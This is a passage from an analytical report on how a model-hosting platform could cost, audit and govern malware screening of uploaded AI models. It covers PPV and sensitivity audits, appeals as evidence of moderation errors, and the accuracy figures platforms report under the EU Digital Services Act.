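The screen with a runtime test costs $94,000 a year and would be worth running for this reason alone in three of the six cases. The version that sends every flag to a reviewer costs $2.5 million and would be worth running in only one. Nobody can say which case is right, so the argument supports a cheap screen much better than an expensive one.

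The share of attacks a screen would stop matters as much as the probability of an attack, but people who appeal to catastrophes tend to leave it out. Without it, a large enough imaginary harm could justify any screen, including one that flags models at random. If a screen would certainly miss a $10 billion attack, the size of the damage is irrelevant. A screen's record against researchers' demonstrations is poor evidence of how it would perform against someone capable of such an attack.

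The possibility of catastrophe is a reason to spend more on security overall, and especially on alternatives to screening that don't depend on recognising the attack, such as safer formats. Many false alarms could even increase the risk, because reviewers would be more likely to overlook a real attack that had been flagged.

### Measuring a screen that is already running

An audit needs to find what the screen missed, but for malware, checking random passed uploads by hand is expensive. Reviewing 3,000 a year would cost about $60,000. If reviewers found no malware, the platform could conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passed uploads are malicious, and the rate was probably lower than that before any screening.

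A better plan than checking random uploads by hand is to run a different kind of test on a large random sample of uploads that passed the screen, and have people review only what it flags. The platform should sample downloads as well as uploads. Random checks by hand are more useful when the target is more common, as with tools for making sexual images.

The platform should also keep a record of every dangerous model found after passing the screen. Each entry should give the number of downloads before removal and the reason for the miss, such as an unreadable format, a crash or a later change to the file. Together with the number of dangerous models the screen caught, this record gives an upper limit on sensitivity. If the screen caught 40 and people later found 10 that it had missed, its sensitivity was at most 80%, because there may be others that nobody has found.

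Operators should calculate PPV every month for each rule and each type of target. The overall figure can fall because a new rule is bad or because attacks have become rarer, and these causes need different responses.

Appeals are a useful warning but a poor estimate of the error rate. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from Meta. In late 2024, Meta's quarterly actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts. Appeal data can't show how many, because not everyone appeals.

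Suppose a platform removes 1,000 models and 100 of the removals are wrong. If only a tenth of the innocent uploaders appeal and all of them win, the platform will reverse 1% of its removals, although 10% were wrong. Analysts should therefore also recheck a random sample of removals. Appeals still matter to the people who make them, and under Hugging Face's policy, EU users can take an unresolved complaint to an independent dispute body (ConductAtlas).

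### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish some of these figures. Their reports must cover any automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) of each automated system that removes content. They must also report how many internal appeals they upheld or reversed and, where applicable, estimate how many people saw banned material before the platform acted. For a platform that hosts AI models, the natural equivalent of that estimate is the number of downloads before removal.

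Very large platforms report every six months and others once a year. The Commission's list of reports from very large platforms, in *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, includes none from Hugging Face. The first full yearly reports in the new format cover 2026 and are due by the end of February 2027.

The first reports from social media companies show how little such figures can mean. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the numbers that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. This table shows four of the platforms. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming they all describe the same set of items.

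| Platform | Accuracy | Precision (PPV) | Recall (sensitivity) | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.80% | 97.60% | 93.80% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84.00% | 94.00% | 95.00% | Impossible |

YouTube's figures imply that its system missed 99.85% of the material it was meant to detect, yet classified 98.92% of items correctly. A system that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy, because only about 1.1% of the items broke the rules. YouTube may have used an unusual definition of recall, but its accuracy figure can't be used to check this.

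TikTok's figures make sense only if about 96% of the items it measured broke its rules. That can't be true of everything on TikTok, so it probably measured a sample of posts already under suspicion. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would imply an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. The figures may be averages over different systems. It would be a mistake to compare any of these platforms by their published scores.

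The platforms' totals are also inconsistent. The Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the new format would let people check the reports against its database of individual moderation decisions. Trujillo and colleagues did this and found that LinkedIn had reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, while the database had about 150,000.

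Davy argues that the DSA mostly has platforms report counts of what they do, when the public needs to know how often their decisions are correct. The new template partly addresses this by including precision and recall, but only for automated removals. A malware scanner that only adds a warning label might not be covered, even though a wrong label can harm an uploader and a missing one can harm users. A model platform that wanted to be judged fairly would publish the full two-by-two table for each target and explain how it chose the sample and who checked the results.

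### Rules for starting, changing and stopping

Before launch, a platform should run a new scanner for about four weeks without showing its labels. At 3,000 uploads a day, that would cover 84,000 models, including perhaps 67 malicious ones. Staff would remove any malicious model they confirmed, but uploaders would see no false warnings. The platform could then work out the break-even value from its own figures and decide whether to launch the scanner.

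A platform should also decide in advance which results would make it change the screen, because a team that has run a scanner for a year can easily find reasons to continue. These limits are examples, and each platform should set its own based on its costs.

| Result | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A rule raises 200 flags and none is malicious | The rule's PPV is probably below 1.5% | Use the rule only to trigger a runtime test |
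| Quarantined models wait more than a day for review | Quarantine is costing innocent uploaders more than planned | Release the lowest-risk models with a label, or add reviewers |
| Successful appeals double but removals do not | More removals are wrong | Recheck a random sample and suspend the rule responsible |
| Outsiders find more dangerous models among passed uploads than the screen catches | Sensitivity is below 50% | Add or replace a scanner |
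| For a year, each real attack stopped costs more than it would by another method | The money would do more good elsewhere | End that part of the screen and fund the alternative |

A year without any catches could mean that the scanner is missing attacks or that attacks are rare. The platform should first run known malicious models through the scanner. If the scanner misses them, it is broken. If it detects them, and a different kind of test finds nothing among the uploads it passed, the attacks it looks for have probably become very rare. The platform could then stop reviewing every flag for those attacks and test a random sample of uploads instead. It would return to full screening if it found a real attack in the sample.

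A change in technology can also make a screen unnecessary. If a platform stopped accepting pickle files and converted the old ones, it should turn off its scanner for malicious pickles. The scanner could no longer catch anything, but it could still raise false alarms and make people feel safer than they are.
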